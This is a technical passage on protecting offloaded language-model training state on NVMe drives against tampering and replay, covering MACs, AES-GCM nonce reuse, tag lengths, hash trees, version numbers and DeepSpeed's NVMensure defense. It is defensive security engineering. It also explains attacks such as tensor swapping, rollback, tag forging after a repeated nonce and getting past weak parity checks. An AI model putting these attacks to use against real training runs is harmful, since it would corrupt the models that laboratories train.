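In this formula, $H$ is a secret number derived from the key, not a hash function. The multiplications are in a finite field with $2^{128}$ elements. $N$ is a nonce, a number that the program must use only once with each key, and $E_K(N)$ is the nonce padded to a full block and then encrypted.

AES-GCM also encrypts the data. Encryption alone wouldn't protect it from changes, because in the counter mode that GCM uses, flipping a bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the decrypted data. An attacker could flip the top exponent bit of a master weight without knowing its value, which is all the overflow attack in NVMevade requires. The AES-GCM tag covers the encrypted data, and the decryption function returns either the original data or an error. A laboratory can use HMAC or GMAC if it doesn't mind the storage operator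 reading its weights, or AES-GCM, which encrypts and authenticates in one operation, if the weights are secret.

| Function | Size in bits | Detects accidents | Stops attackers if the value is in trusted memory | Stops attackers if the value is beside the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 8 | Some | No | No |
| CRC-32 | 32 | Nearly all | No | No |
| MD5 | 128 | Yes | Yes, unless they helped create the data | No |
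| SHA-256, BLAKE2, BLAKE3 | Usually 256 | Yes | Yes | No |
| HMAC with SHA-256 | Up to 256 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GMAC, AES-GCM | Up to 128 | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a nonce repeats |

The last column applies to altered data, not to replayed copies.

### Binding a tag to its place

A tag computed from the data alone proves that the program wrote these bytes at some time, somewhere. An attacker can still move valid data to the wrong place. To prevent this, the program includes the context in the calculation:

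$$\text{tag}=\mathrm{MAC}(\text{key},\ \text{data},\ \text{name},\ \text{offset},\ \text{length},\ \text{version}).$$

| Input | What an attacker could otherwise substitute |
|---|---|
| Key, new for each run | A chunk from another run |
| Data | Altered numbers |
| Name | Another tensor of the same size |
| Offset | Another part of the same tensor |
| Length | The same bytes, divided differently between data and context |
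| Version | An earlier copy of the same chunk |

An attacker can easily swap tensors because many have the same size. The layers of a transformer usually have identical shapes, and each weight matrix has two Adam moments of the same size as the matrix. Suppose an attacker swaps the files for the first and second moments of a weight whose gradient has long been 0.001. The program reads 0.000001 as the first moment and 0.001 as the second, and the next update is about 300 times too small. If the gradient had been −0.001, the second moment would be negative and have no real square root. (These results are calculated from the update rule with $\beta_1=0.9$, not measured in an experiment.) If the tag covers the tensor's name, both files fail the check. When several processes share a key, the name must also identify the process, because ZeRO stage 3 gives each GPU its own part of every tensor.

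The length is needed even though shortening the data already changes the input to the MAC. The MAC processes its input as one long string, and without fixed boundaries different inputs can produce the same string. For example, a tensor called "layer1" at offset 23 and one called "layer12" at offset 3 would both contribute "layer123". GMAC has a similar problem with zeros. Blocks of zeros at the start add nothing to the sum in its formula, so without the block that records the lengths, all-zero chunks of any size would give the same result. An optimizer moment at the start of training is one such chunk.

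When the program checks a tag, it must take the context from its own request, not from the file. If it requests the second moment of layer 12 but checks the tag using the name in the file's header, an attacker can supply a different file whose header and tag match. The file may still contain a copy of the name for convenience, as long as the check doesn't rely on it.

In AES-GCM, the context can go into the associated data, an extra input that the tag covers but that stays unencrypted. Chrapek and colleagues designed Hazel to use the sector number as associated data, so that nobody can swap sectors undetected. Each drive also has its own key, so data encrypted for one drive fails the tag check on another. But in their prototype, adding associated data would have meant copying each buffer to suit the hardware accelerator, so they put the sector number in 38 bits of the 96-bit nonce instead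 and used the other 58 bits as a counter. The nonce is also an input to the tag, so this ties the data to its sector just as well.

The version is necessary because a MAC's security guarantee does not cover replay. The overview *Authenticated Encryption* explains that, in the formal definition, presenting an old message with its old tag does not count as a forgery. Dworkin suggests including a message number or timestamp to detect replays. To check freshness, the training program also needs a trustworthy source for the version it expects.

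### Guessing a tag, and what to do when a check fails

An attacker without the key can still guess a $t$-bit tag, and a random guess is right with probability $2^{-t}$, or about 1 in 4.3 billion for 32 bits and 1 in $3.4\times10^{38}$ for 128 bits. The practical risk depends on how many guesses the attacker gets.

If the run halts at the first failed check, the attacker gets only one wrong guess. Even a 32-bit tag would then be hard to forge, though a wrong guess still stops the run. But many programs retry a failed read, because the fault might be temporary. If the program retries without limit, the attacker can return a new guess each time. At 10 GB/s, a program could check 2.4 million 4 KiB sectors per second, and the attacker could try every 32-bit tag in about 29 minutes. Trying every 64-bit tag would take about 240,000 years.

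NIST's *Block Cipher Modes*, a standard for a related tag called CMAC, gives a rule for choosing the length. If the program stops using a key after $F$ failed checks, and the acceptable probability of a forgery is $R$, then

$$t\ge\log_2(F/R).$$

A 30-bit tag is enough if the system allows 1,024 failed verifications and accepts a risk of about one in a million that a forgery passes. NIST's HMAC draft includes an example with a stricter risk limit of $2^{-40}$, where a 64-bit tag allows about 16.8 million failed verifications. For tags shorter than 64 bits, NIST asks for a careful analysis of the risks.

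The count of failed checks has to include every machine that uses the key. A production system that automatically restarts from a checkpoint with the same key gives the attacker another guess each time, so the count has to carry over between restarts or the restarted run needs a new key. Skipping the training step after a failed check, as DeepSpeed does after an overflow, would let an attacker waste GPU time by repeatedly causing skips, without forging anything. Rereading the data once or twice and then halting would tolerate a passing fault and barely increase the chance of a forgery.

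ANSSI's guidance generally recommends tags of at least 96 bits, but tolerates 64 bits if the program performs no more than $2^{20}$ checks with one key, including successful ones. With a tag on every 4 KiB sector, a run would reach that limit after reading 4.3 GB, which takes less than half a second at 10 GB/s. With 4 GB chunks, the optimizer state of a 10-billion-parameter model needs 30 checks per step, so the run would reach the limit after about 35,000 steps.

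GCM and GMAC need longer tags than HMAC when the chunks are large. Dworkin warns that a known attack forges a tag with a probability of about $n/2^t$, where $n$ is the number of 16-byte blocks and $t$ is the tag length in bits. A 4 GB chunk has 250 million blocks, so the probability is about $2^{-100}$ with a 128-bit tag. With a 64-bit tag, it is about 1 in 74 billion, compared with 1 in 18 quintillion for a random guess. Dworkin therefore restricts 64-bit tags to messages of at most 32 MiB, with no more than 131,072 checks per key at that size.

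*GCM-SST* (Campagna, 2026), a proposal for a variant of GCM, points out that a successful forgery in GCM can also reveal $H$, which allows the attacker to forge more tags. Attackers can nearly always tell whether a forgery worked. In a training run, they need only see whether the program goes on to read the next chunk. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) announced that the coming revision of GCM will drop all tags shorter than 96 bits. Training programs have little reason to shorten the full 128-bit tag, since its 16 bytes are only 0.4% of a 4 KiB sector and a negligible fraction of a 4 GB chunk.

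### How a restored counter breaks AES-GCM

GCM is secure only if the program never uses the same nonce for two different inputs under one key. Dworkin calls this requirement almost as important as keeping the key secret. If the program does repeat a nonce, the term $E_K(N)$ in the two tags is identical and cancels out:

$$T\oplus T'=(X_1\oplus X_1')H^{n}\oplus\dots\oplus(X_n\oplus X_n')H.$$

The attacker can read both tags and all the blocks on the drive, so $H$ is the only unknown. The equation has at most $n$ solutions, and a second repeated nonce usually leaves only one. With $H$, the attacker can alter any chunk protected by the same key and calculate a valid tag for it.

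A repeated nonce also weakens the encryption. Counter mode encrypts data by XORing it with a sequence of bits that depends only on the key and the nonce. If two chunks are encrypted with the same key and nonce, the XOR of the encrypted chunks equals the XOR of the original data. Once the attacker knows $H$ and the original contents of a chunk, they can replace it with contents of their choice. The initial optimizer moments would be an easy target, since the attacker knows that they are zeros.

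Programs often use a counter to make nonces unique, and an ordinary restart can set it back. Suppose a run saves its nonce counter with the rest of the training state in a checkpoint at step 4,000 and crashes at step 4,300. The restarted program loads the checkpoint and encrypts the new results of steps 4,001 to 4,300 with the nonces it used before the crash. Anyone who copied the drive before the restart now has pairs of chunks encrypted with the same nonce. This can happen without any tampering, though an attacker could use a rollback attack to cause it repeatedly. GPU training is usually not repeatable down to the last bit, so the two chunks in a pair usually contain different data. If the data were identical, the encrypted chunks would be too, and they would reveal nothing new.

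For offloaded scratch data, the simplest remedy is to generate a new random key whenever the program starts. The restarted run rewrites the scratch files, so it doesn't need the old key. Checkpoints must remain readable after a restart, and for such cases Dworkin describes saving the counter in advance. The program regularly records a value ahead of the one in use and continues from the recorded value after a power failure, which skips some nonces but never repeats any. The recorded value must be in non-volatile memory that an attacker can't roll back. If a program can't recover its counter, Dworkin requires it to stop encrypting until it has a new key.

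Several processes can share a key if each uses its own range of nonces. Dworkin suggests 32 bits to identify the device and 64 bits for its counter. The sector number alone would not work as a nonce, because it would repeat every time the program overwrote the sector.

### How much data one key can protect

The program can avoid counters by choosing each 96-bit nonce at random. It then has nothing to restore after a crash, but two nonces may be equal. The probability of this is about $q^2/2^{97}$ for $q$ encryptions. Dworkin requires this probability to stay below $2^{-32}$ and limits each key to $2^{32}$ encryptions, which gives a probability of about $2^{-33}$.

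How much data this allows depends on how much the program encrypts in one operation. If it encrypts 4 KiB sectors separately, the limit is

$$2^{32}\times 4{,}096\ \text{bytes}=2^{44}\ \text{bytes}\approx 17.6\ \text{TB}.$$

A 10-billion-parameter model with its whole optimizer state on drives writes 120 GB per step and would reach this limit of $2^{32}$ encryptions after 146 steps. With 4 GB chunks, each step needs only 30 encryptions, so reaching the limit would take 143 million steps. GCM allows chunks of this size because a single operation can encrypt up to about 64 GB.

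Chrapek and colleagues give a far smaller limit of 64.1 GB for AES-GCM with random nonces. They calculate the number of encryptions as

$$q\approx\sqrt{-2\cdot 2^{96}\,\log(1-2^{-32})}$$

and multiply it by 16 bytes. The formula requires the natural logarithm, which gives 6.07 billion encryptions and 97.2 GB. A base-10 logarithm gives 4.00 billion and 64.05 GB, which agrees with the published figure apart from rounding, so they appear to have used the wrong logarithm.

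The block size makes a much larger difference. Multiplying by 16 bytes assumes that every AES block needs its own nonce, but GCM needs only one per operation and numbers the blocks inside it with a separate counter. For 4 KiB sectors, the same formula gives 24.9 TB with the natural logarithm and 16.4 TB with the base-10 one, and NIST's rounder limit falls between them. Hazel uses counters instead of random nonces, so the error doesn't make it less secure. But anyone who applied the 64.1 GB limit to the example above would change keys about twice per training step, instead of once every 146 steps.

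Even with larger chunks, the total amount of data limits how long a key can be used. Gueron and Lindell's *Better Bounds for Block Cipher Modes of Operation via Nonce-Based Key Derivation* refers to the standard advice to stop using a key when the probability of some leakage exceeds $2^{-32}$. For collisions between 128-bit blocks, this limit is about $2^{48}$ blocks, or 4.5 PB, which the example run would write in about 37,500 steps. Dworkin considers $2^{64}$ blocks reasonable for most applications, so the stricter limit is a precaution.

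Gueron and Lindell solve this by deriving a new key from the nonce. NIST (2025) listed two designs with longer nonces, XAES-256-GCM and DNDK-GCM, when it began revising GCM. In 2026 it proposed a wider version of GCM with 192-bit nonces and asked whether $2^{64}$ encryptions per key would be enough. Offloaded training state doesn't need any of these, because the program rewrites the optimizer state in every step. It can switch to a new key as it writes and discard the old one after reading the last chunk that used it. To change keys, full-disk encryption would need a separate pass to re-encrypt files that nobody rewrites.

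## Freshness within a run: stored digests, version numbers and hash trees

An authentication tag stored beside its data still matches after an attacker replaces both with an older pair. For this reason, Clarke, Suh and colleagues, in *Towards Constant Bandwidth Overhead Integrity Checking of Untrusted Data*, rejected the simplest design for protecting a processor's memory, in which the tag covers only a value and its address. An attacker who controls the drive can do the same without copying anything, by reporting that a chunk was written but dropping the write. The next read then returns the previous chunk and its tag, which still match.

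XOM (execute-only memory), an early design for a secure processor, hashed each block of memory together with its address. This stopped attackers from moving blocks around, but XOM couldn't detect when a block had been replaced with an older copy. *Caches and Merkle Trees for Efficient Memory Authentication* (Gassend, Suh and colleagues, 2002) describes how to exploit this. If a program copies data out in a loop and keeps the loop counter in memory, an attacker can record the counter once and restore it in every round. This can make the loop run far too long and copy out data that should have stayed secret.

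The training program can detect old data only if something in trusted memory changes with every write.

### A table of current digests

The most direct method is to keep a digest of every chunk in trusted memory, in a table indexed by tensor name and offset. Each time the program writes a chunk, it replaces the chunk's entry with the new digest, and each time it reads a chunk back, it compares the digest of the data it received with the entry.

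An old or altered chunk has a different digest from the one in the table, so a single comparison checks freshness and integrity. The program needs no key and stores no tags on the drive. The digest doesn't have to cover the chunk's name or offset, because the program looks up the entry for the place it asked for. A chunk from another tensor fails the comparison unless its contents are identical, in which case the swap changes nothing.

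Processor designers could stop replay in a similar way by keeping every tag on the chip. Han and colleagues explain that designers use version numbers and trees instead because the chip has too little room for all the tags. A training program that can trust its host memory has far more space for them.

### A trusted version number for each item

A version number takes up less trusted memory than a digest. The tags can then stay on the drive:

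1. To write a chunk, the program raises its version number in trusted memory, say from 100 to 101. It computes the tag from the data, name, offset, length and the number 101, and writes the data and tag to the drive.
2. To read the chunk, it fetches the data and tag, looks up 101 in trusted memory, recomputes the tag with that number and compares the two tags.

If an attacker returns the pair from version 100, the tag on the drive is $\mathrm{MAC}(K,\text{old data},100)$, while the program computes $\mathrm{MAC}(K,\text{old data},101)$. The two tags differ, and nobody can produce the second without the key. Rogers, Chhabra and colleagues make this argument for blocks of processor memory in *Using Address Independent Seed Encryption and Bonsai Merkle Trees*. The version number doesn't have to be secret, but, like the rest of the context, it must not come from the file.

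A four-byte version number allows 4.3 billion writes to each item. Shorter numbers soon return to zero, and old data with the same number would then pass the check again. Rogers and colleagues gave each 64-byte block a 7-bit counter, so they added a 64-bit identifier for each 4 KiB page. When a block's counter overflows, the processor assigns a new identifier to the page and re-encrypts it.

Several chunks can also share a version number. If the program always rewrites a tensor completely, all its chunks have the same version, but their tags still differ because they cover the offset. Trusted memory then holds one number per tensor, while the drive holds a tag for each chunk, so the program can still check any chunk separately. *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020), a memory-protection design for accelerators, points out that this sharing is safe as long as the address is also an input.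 A digest table can't save memory this way, because every chunk has its own digest.

### A tree with one trusted hash

A Merkle tree reduces the trusted data to a single hash, however many chunks there are. Take four chunks, $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$, with digests $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The program joins the digests in pairs and hashes them again:

$$p=H(a\,\|\,b),\qquad q=H(c\,\|\,d),\qquad r=H(p\,\|\,q).$$

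Only the root $r$ stays in trusted memory. The chunks, their digests and the intermediate hashes $p$ and $q$ can all be on the drive.

Suppose an attacker has replaced $A$ with an earlier version, $A^*$. The program reads the chunk as follows:

1. It fetches $A^*$ from the drive, together with $b$ and $q$.
2. It computes $a^*=H(A^*)$, then $p^*=H(a^*\,\|\,b)$ and finally $r^*=H(p^*\,\|\,q)$.
3. It compares $r^*$ with the trusted root $r$. They differ, so it stops.

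The attacker gains nothing by also restoring the old $a$ and $p$, because the program computes these values itself. Restoring the entire drive, including the tree, also fails because the hashes would be consistent with each other but would lead to the old root instead of the current one.

Writing needs more care. Suppose the program wants to replace $A$ with a new version, $A'$, and the attacker has meanwhile restored an old version of the neighboring chunk, $B^*$, and its digest, $b^*$:

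1. The program fetches the current $a$, $b$ and $q$ from the drive and checks that $H(H(a\,\|\,b)\,\|\,q)$ equals $r$. Because the drive returns $b^*$ instead of $b$, the check fails and the program stops.
2. If the check had succeeded, the program would compute $a'=H(A')$, $p'=H(a'\,\|\,b)$ and $r'=H(p'\,\|\,q)$.
3. It would then write $A'$, $a'$ and $p'$ to the drive and replace $r$ with $r'$ in trusted memory.

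The first step is easy to leave out because the program is about to overwrite $A$ and does not need $B$. Without it, the program would compute $p'=H(a'\,\|\,b^*)$ and store a root that matches the old chunk, so every later check would accept $B^*$ and reject the correct $B$. Clarke and colleagues include this check of the neighbors in their update procedure. In an optimizer step, the program has usually just read the chunk it is about to write, so it can keep the verified $b$ and $q$ in trusted memory instead of fetching them again.

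With a branching factor of $m$, meaning that each hash covers $m$ items, a tree over $n$ chunks has about $\log_m n$ levels. Without caching, every read and write has to go through all of them. Gassend and colleagues shortened these checks by keeping recently verified hashes in the processor's cache. Because the cache is trusted, a hash stored there can serve as the root of everything below it, and a check can stop at the first cached hash it reaches. In their simulations of ordinary programs, protection made some programs up to ten times slower without this caching, but slowed most by less than 25% with it. Hazel, by Chrapek and colleagues, adapts the Merkle tree to large drives.

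### Version numbers under the tree

If even the version numbers take up too much trusted memory, the program can store them on the drive and build the tree over them instead of over the data. Each chunk still has its own tag, which covers its version number. Rogers and colleagues call this arrangement a Bonsai Merkle tree because it is much smaller than a tree over the data.

To read a chunk, the program fetches its version number, checks that number against the trusted root, and then uses it to check the chunk's tag. If an attacker restores only the old data and tag, the tag doesn't match the current version number. If they also restore the old version number, the tag matches, but the version number fails the tree check. *Streamlining Integrity Tree Updates for Secure Persistent Non-Volatile Memory* (2020) explains that a tag needs only one input known to be fresh. Intel used the same idea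 in SGX, its first widely used trusted execution environment.

Rogers and colleagues simulated a processor with 64-byte blocks and a 1 MB cache. In memory-intensive programs, the hashes of an ordinary tree took up as much as half of that cache. Switching to a Bonsai tree reduced the average slowdown on 21 standard benchmark programs from 12.1% to 1.8%, and the memory overhead of protection from 33.5% to 21.5%. Their processor already kept a counter for each block for encryption, so the version numbers added no overhead. A training program that authenticates its data without encrypting it would have to add version numbers.

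### Small blocks or whole tensors

How much trusted memory these methods need depends mainly on how finely the program divides its data. A model with 10 billion parameters has 160 GB of training state. In blocks of 4 KiB, this makes

$$\frac{160\times10^9}{4{,}096}\approx 39\ \text{million blocks}.$$

At 16 bytes per block, the digests or tags take up 625 MB. The table compares this with other sizes. The last row assumes 400 weight tensors, each with a working copy, a gradient, a master copy and two moments. Han and colleagues likewise counted only a few hundred tensors in the optimizer updates of the models they examined.

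| Size of one item | Items | 16-byte digests | Tree levels at branching factor 16 | Time to read one item at 10 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 2.5 billion | 40 GB | 8 | 6 nanoseconds |
| 4 KiB | 39 million | 625 MB | 7 | 0.4 microseconds |
| 1 MiB | 153,000 | 2.4 MB | 5 | 0.1 milliseconds |
| One tensor, 80 MB on average | 2,000 | 32 KB | 3 | 8 milliseconds |

If the attacker controls only the drive, the program can keep the whole 625 MB table in host memory and doesn't need a tree, since a server that trains such a model normally has hundreds of gigabytes of memory. If only the processor chip is trusted, even the 2.4 MB table for 1 MiB chunks would take up on-chip cache space that data could otherwise use.

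The extra traffic from a seven-level tree depends more on the order of access than on the number of levels. At each level the program fetches a group of 16 hashes, or 256 bytes, so reading a single 4 KiB block with no hashes cached adds 1,792 bytes, or 44%. But the optimizer goes through its data in order, so the program can keep the current group from every level in trusted memory, which takes less than 2 KB, and fetch each group only once per pass. The block digests and the hashes above them total 667 MB, so reading the full 160 GB takes about 0.4% more traffic. Writing the updated hashes adds about as much again.

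A Bonsai tree over the same blocks would contain 156 MB of four-byte version numbers and about 10 MB of hashes. The 625 MB of tags would remain on the drive outside the tree. This is more data in total than the ordinary tree needs, but the program would have to check only 166 MB of it against the root, instead of 667 MB.

With one digest per tensor, the table shrinks to 32 KB, but the program has to read a whole tensor before it can verify any of it. This hardly matters when the optimizer needs the whole tensor anyway, but it matters more when the program needs only a small part. For example, an embedding table for 128,000 words, with 4,096 four-byte numbers per word, takes up 2.1 GB. The program would have to read all 2.1 GB to check the 16 KB for one word, and hash all of it again after changing that word. The program also needs a trusted buffer large enough for the whole tensor.

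A shared version number avoids most of these problems. The program keeps one number per tensor in trusted memory and a tag for every 1 MiB chunk on the drive. The version numbers take up 8 KB or less, and the program can verify each chunk as it arrives. This works as long as the program always rewrites the whole tensor. If it changes only one chunk, it must either give that chunk its own version number or recompute the tags of all the others.

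### Deriving the version from the step number

For a program that can read and write in any order, a tree is close to optimal. Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa (2024), in *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead*, studied checkers that must return either the correct value or an error after every operation. They proved that if the trusted memory is much smaller than the data, a checker for $n$ items needs on the order of $\log n/\log\log n$ accesses to untrusted storage for each read or write. This holds even if the checker chooses its accesses at random or adapts them to what it has read. A checker that uses far fewer accesses per read needs many more per write.

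If the program writes each optimizer tensor exactly once per step, the step number can serve as the tensor's version number, and training doesn't need a checker that handles every order of reads and writes. Before update 101, the program expects every master weight and moment to have version 100, and it writes the results with version 101. Trusted memory has to hold only the key and one counter. Hua and colleagues, who generate version numbers this way inside an accelerator, give two conditions: each write to the same location must use a different number, and each read must use the number from the latest write there. Training runs can violate either condition if the program uses the wrong counter.

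Skipped steps violate the second condition. If DeepSpeed skips the optimizer step in iteration 101 because of an overflow, the data on the drive still has version 100. A program that counted iterations would look for version 101 in iteration 102 and reject valid data, so it should count completed updates instead. Code outside DeepSpeed can detect a skip caused by overflow by reading a property of the DeepSpeed wrapper in Hugging Face's Accelerate library. Adam's counter $t$ normally counts completed updates, so it can serve as the version number if the program keeps it in trusted memory. If $t$ were stored with the tensors, an attacker could restore old tensors and the matching old $t$ together.

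Gradient accumulation violates the first condition. A program that splits a batch into eight micro-batches may write the gradient sum to the drive eight times before it updates the weights. If it uses the number of the coming update as the version number, all eight sums have the same version. An attacker could then return the sum written after the third micro-batch in place of the one written after the seventh, and micro-batches four to seven would have no effect on the model. If the program also derived its AES-GCM nonces from the version number, it would encrypt all eight sums with the same nonce.

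Gradients therefore need a counter that rises with every micro-batch and never goes back, even when the program skips an update. DeepSpeed already has a suitable micro-step counter. According to code in a GitHub issue that Lightrun reposted, DeepSpeed adds one to it after every micro-batch and updates the model only when the count completes a full batch. The weights and moments can instead use the number of completed updates.

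Some tensors follow neither schedule. Frozen weights in fine-tuning never change, so they keep the version from the start of the run. Some programs save time by updating only the embeddings of words that occur in the batch. The data then determines which rows the program writes, so it can't compute each row's version from the step number. Hua and colleagues allow an accelerator to skip some writes under a shared version number, but only if it doesn't need to read the skipped locations later. An optimizer does need to read them, so the program should keep a table of version numbers for such a tensor or rewrite all its rows at every update.

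GreedySnake runs the end of one optimizer step alongside the next forward pass. During this overlap, a single global counter would give the wrong version number for some tensors. The program can avoid this by attaching the update number to each read and write request when it schedules the request.

Sharding, which divides each tensor among several GPUs, causes little trouble in synchronous training. Every process writes its own parts once per update, so all the parts have the same version number, and the process's identity in the tag distinguishes them. The processes must agree on whether to skip a step, but they already need to do this to keep all parts of the model on the same update. If they use hash trees, each process can have its own tree and root, so no two processes need to update the same hash.

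Resharding is harder because no existing tag covers the new parts. If a run moves from eight GPUs to four, for example, each new part may combine two old ones. The program must read the old parts under their old names and version numbers, check them, join them in trusted memory and write the result with a new tag. "Part 3 of the master weights after update 5,000" may then refer to different data in the old and new layouts. To distinguish the two, the program can include the number of parts in the tag or switch to a new key. This problem seldom affects scratch files, since a run that restarts on a different number of GPUs writes them anew, but it does affect checkpoints. DeepSpeed's documentation says that its old elastic checkpoints no longer work with ZeRO stage 3 and refers users to a separate format called Universal Checkpointing.

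In one design, the user's code must specify a version number for every tensor it writes to memory. Han and colleagues doubt that programmers can do this by hand for large language-model training, because parallel training splits and merges tensors in ways that are hard to trace. Assigning versions is easier when offloading to files, because all transfers go through one library, where the file, the process and the current update are known. A run that goes back to an earlier checkpoint repeats its step numbers, which is another reason to use a new key after every restart.

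### Why a set of accepted digests is not enough

If a program keeps a set of the digests of all the chunks it has written, instead of a table, and accepts any chunk whose digest is in the set, it will detect altered data but not old data. The digest of a chunk from step 100 is still in the set at step 200, so the program would accept the old chunk. It would also accept a chunk in the wrong place unless the digest covers the name and offset.

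The set gives freshness only if the program removes a chunk's old digest whenever it writes a new version. This rules out an ordinary Bloom filter, which stores a set compactly but approximately in an array of bits that all start at zero. To add a digest, the program derives several positions from it and sets the bits there to one. To look up a digest, it checks whether the bits at those positions are all one. Different digests can share a bit, so clearing the bits of an old digest might also remove a current one. A counting Bloom filter allows removal because it has a small counter at each position instead of a bit. If the program rewrites all the data in every step, it can instead start an empty filter for each step and discard the previous step's filter once it has read everything.

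If the program never removes old digests, the filter soon fails to detect even altered data. For 39 million blocks, a filter that wrongly accepts 1% of random data takes up about 47 MB and uses seven positions per digest. If the program adds digests for 120 GB of new optimizer state in every step, this filter accepts about 99% of random data after ten steps.

Even a 1% error rate is far too high for security. An attacker who can read the chunks on the drive and knows how the program chooses the positions can rebuild the filter and try out small alterations until one passes, which takes about 100 attempts. Making the filter as hard to fool as a 128-bit digest would take about 185 bits per block, so the filter would be larger than the table it was supposed to replace. (These figures come from the standard formulas for Bloom filters.)

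Clarke and colleagues describe a method that detects replay by comparing what a program has written to storage with what it has read back. The program stores a time stamp with each value and keeps in trusted memory two running hashes that don't depend on the order of their inputs. One hash covers the address, value and time stamp of every item the program has written, and the other covers those of every item it has read. After each read, the program writes the item back with a new time stamp. To check the storage, it reads every item one last time and compares the two hashes, which match if each write corresponds to exactly one read. If an attacker has returned an old value, that value appears twice among the reads but only once among the writes, and the value that should have been returned doesn't appear among the reads at all.

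The method needs no tree, and the work per access doesn't grow with the amount of data. The final read is normally the most work, but an optimizer already reads and rewrites all its data in every step, so frequent checks would add little to a training run. However, the program uses the data before checking it. Clarke and colleagues require a check only before a critical operation, such as signing a result, which in training could be saving a checkpoint. Rogers and colleagues object that long intervals between checks leave a system open to attack. A failed check also doesn't identify which chunk was old, and by then the optimizer has used that chunk to update the weights, so the run has to go back to the last checkpoint that passed.

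## Checking offloaded tensors in DeepSpeed, and the price of each security level

NVMensure adds integrity and freshness checks to DeepSpeed for training data offloaded to NVMe drives. Krauß, Götz and Dmitrienko published it in 2023 together with the NVMevade attack and called it the first defense to guarantee both properties. Across the 22 configurations they tested, overhead ranged from 9.8% to 64.2%, depending on the security level. A 10-day run would take about 11 days at the lowest overhead and more than 16 at the highest.

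### A check inside the storage library

NVMensure is C++ code within DeepNVMe, the library that DeepSpeed uses to read and write offloaded files. According to DeepSpeed's tutorial, ZeRO-Infinity uses the library for parameters, gradients and optimizer state, so a check there can cover all three without changing the user's training script. Each call to the library includes a file name and the buffer that holds the tensor, which is enough to find the right digest and check the tensor against it.

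When the program reads a file in the background, it can't check the data until wait() returns, which happens once the data has arrived. If one wait() covers several transfers, the program can't start hashing the first chunk until the last one has arrived. To hash each chunk as it arrives, the program has to wait for each one separately.

The program can compute the digest while it writes a tensor to storage, because both operations only read the buffer. Nothing may change the buffer until both have finished. The tutorial warns that modifying a tensor during a background write can corrupt the file. With a digest check, this programming error would look like an attack, because the file would contain a mixture of old and new values and fail the check at the next read.

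Most of the functions in NVMensure have no secret key, so the digests must stay in trusted memory. Host memory is sufficient against NVMevade's attacker, but not against a hostile administrator.

DeepNVMe has gained features since 2023 that a check would have to handle. It used to transfer only whole files, but since DeepSpeed version 0.17.1 it can read part of a file from a given offset. One digest for the whole file can't verify such a read, so the program needs a digest for each piece. DeepNVMe can also use NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage, which transfers data between the drive and GPU memory without a buffer in host memory. Code running on the CPU can't hash that data in transit, so the GPU would have to compute the digest.

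A digest table indexed by the names of DeepSpeed's offloaded files works during a run but is useless after a restart. DeepSpeed's *Nvme offload checkpoint*, the description of a code change, explains that these names came from each parameter's memory address. The addresses differed between runs, so every run left more files on the drive. A leftover file could also have the same name as a current one, though its digest would normally not match.

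How a program can respond to a failed check depends on whether it can recompute the data. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes a similar check for vLLM, which serves trained language models to users. vLLM stores intermediate results for the beginnings of prompts and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way. The defense hashes each block of these results when the block is complete and again at every reuse. If the digests differ, it discards the block and recomputes it from the model's weights. Training state is harder to recompute. An optimizer moment depends on the gradients of many earlier steps, so once the correct copy is gone, the run has to return to a checkpoint.

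### What the cheaper functions miss

Krauß and colleagues name five check functions in their notes on the DeepSpeed version. The simplest is the longitudinal redundancy check (LRC), a parity check of the kind described earlier. BLAKE2bp is a variant of BLAKE2 that splits its input into four streams so four cores can work on it at once. The table applies when the check value is in trusted memory.

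| Function | Code used in NVMensure | What it fails to detect |
|---|---|---|
| LRC | The researchers' own C++ | Any change that the attacker offsets by adjusting one more byte |
| CRC-32 | The researchers' own C++ | Any change that the attacker offsets by adjusting 32 more bits |
| MD5 | C++ reference code | Nothing known, unless the attacker helped create the data |
| BLAKE2bp | C++ reference code | Nothing known |
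| SHA-256 | Optimized code in the operating system's kernel | Nothing known |

Even the weak functions would catch most of what NVMevade did in the experiments. Random bit flips and unmodified old copies preserve the check value only by chance, about once in 256 cases for an 8-bit LRC and far more rarely for CRC-32. An attacker who knows about the check could get past LRC by restoring an old file and correcting the parity in the lowest byte of a single weight, which would change that weight by at most 0.003%. So LRC and CRC-32 protect against accidents and attackers who don't expect a check, while the other three functions also stop attackers who do.

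The abstract gives the lowest and highest overhead but not the functions that produced them. A ranking by speed would also depend partly on how each function was implemented. Programmers usually write reference code to be clear and portable, while the kernel's SHA-256 can use special processor instructions, so MD5 could be slower than SHA-256 in such a test even though it requires less arithmetic. The results therefore don't show how fast an optimized version of BLAKE2bp would be. A laboratory choosing a function today should measure the fastest available code for each candidate on its own machine.

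The bibliography also includes work on Bloom filters, false negatives in counting Bloom filters, and cuckoo filters, though no filter appears in the implementation notes. A cuckoo filter stores a short fingerprint of each digest in one of two possible buckets, and if both are full, it moves one of the fingerprints there to its alternative bucket. Unlike an ordinary Bloom filter, it allows deletion, so the program could remove a chunk's old digest after each write. But short fingerprints sometimes match by accident, and with 16-bit fingerprints and four per bucket, the usual design accepts about one wrong digest in 8,000.

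Counting Bloom filters can also make the opposite mistake and reject valid data. If the filter wrongly accepts an altered chunk and the program then deletes that chunk's digest, the deletion lowers counters that belong to other chunks. One of those chunks may later fail its check and stop the run, even though it was never altered. A filter would have little benefit, because host memory has room for a table of exact digests.

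### The time for one step

A check can add anything from nothing to more than the entire transfer time, depending on the speed of the drives and on whether hashing overlaps with the transfers. Let $R$ and $W$ be the bytes that one step reads and writes, $b_r$ and $b_w$ the drive's read and write rates, and $h$ the rate at which the computer can hash. The transfers take $D$ seconds and the hashing takes $H$:

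$$D=\frac{R}{b_r}+\frac{W}{b_w},\qquad H=\frac{R+W}{h}.$$

The program hashes every chunk twice, once when it writes the chunk and once when it reads it back. If it transfers and hashes in turn, the two times add up. If it hashes one chunk while the drive transfers another, the longer of the two determines the total:

$$T_{\text{serial}}=D+H,\qquad T_{\text{overlapped}}\approx\max(D,H).$$

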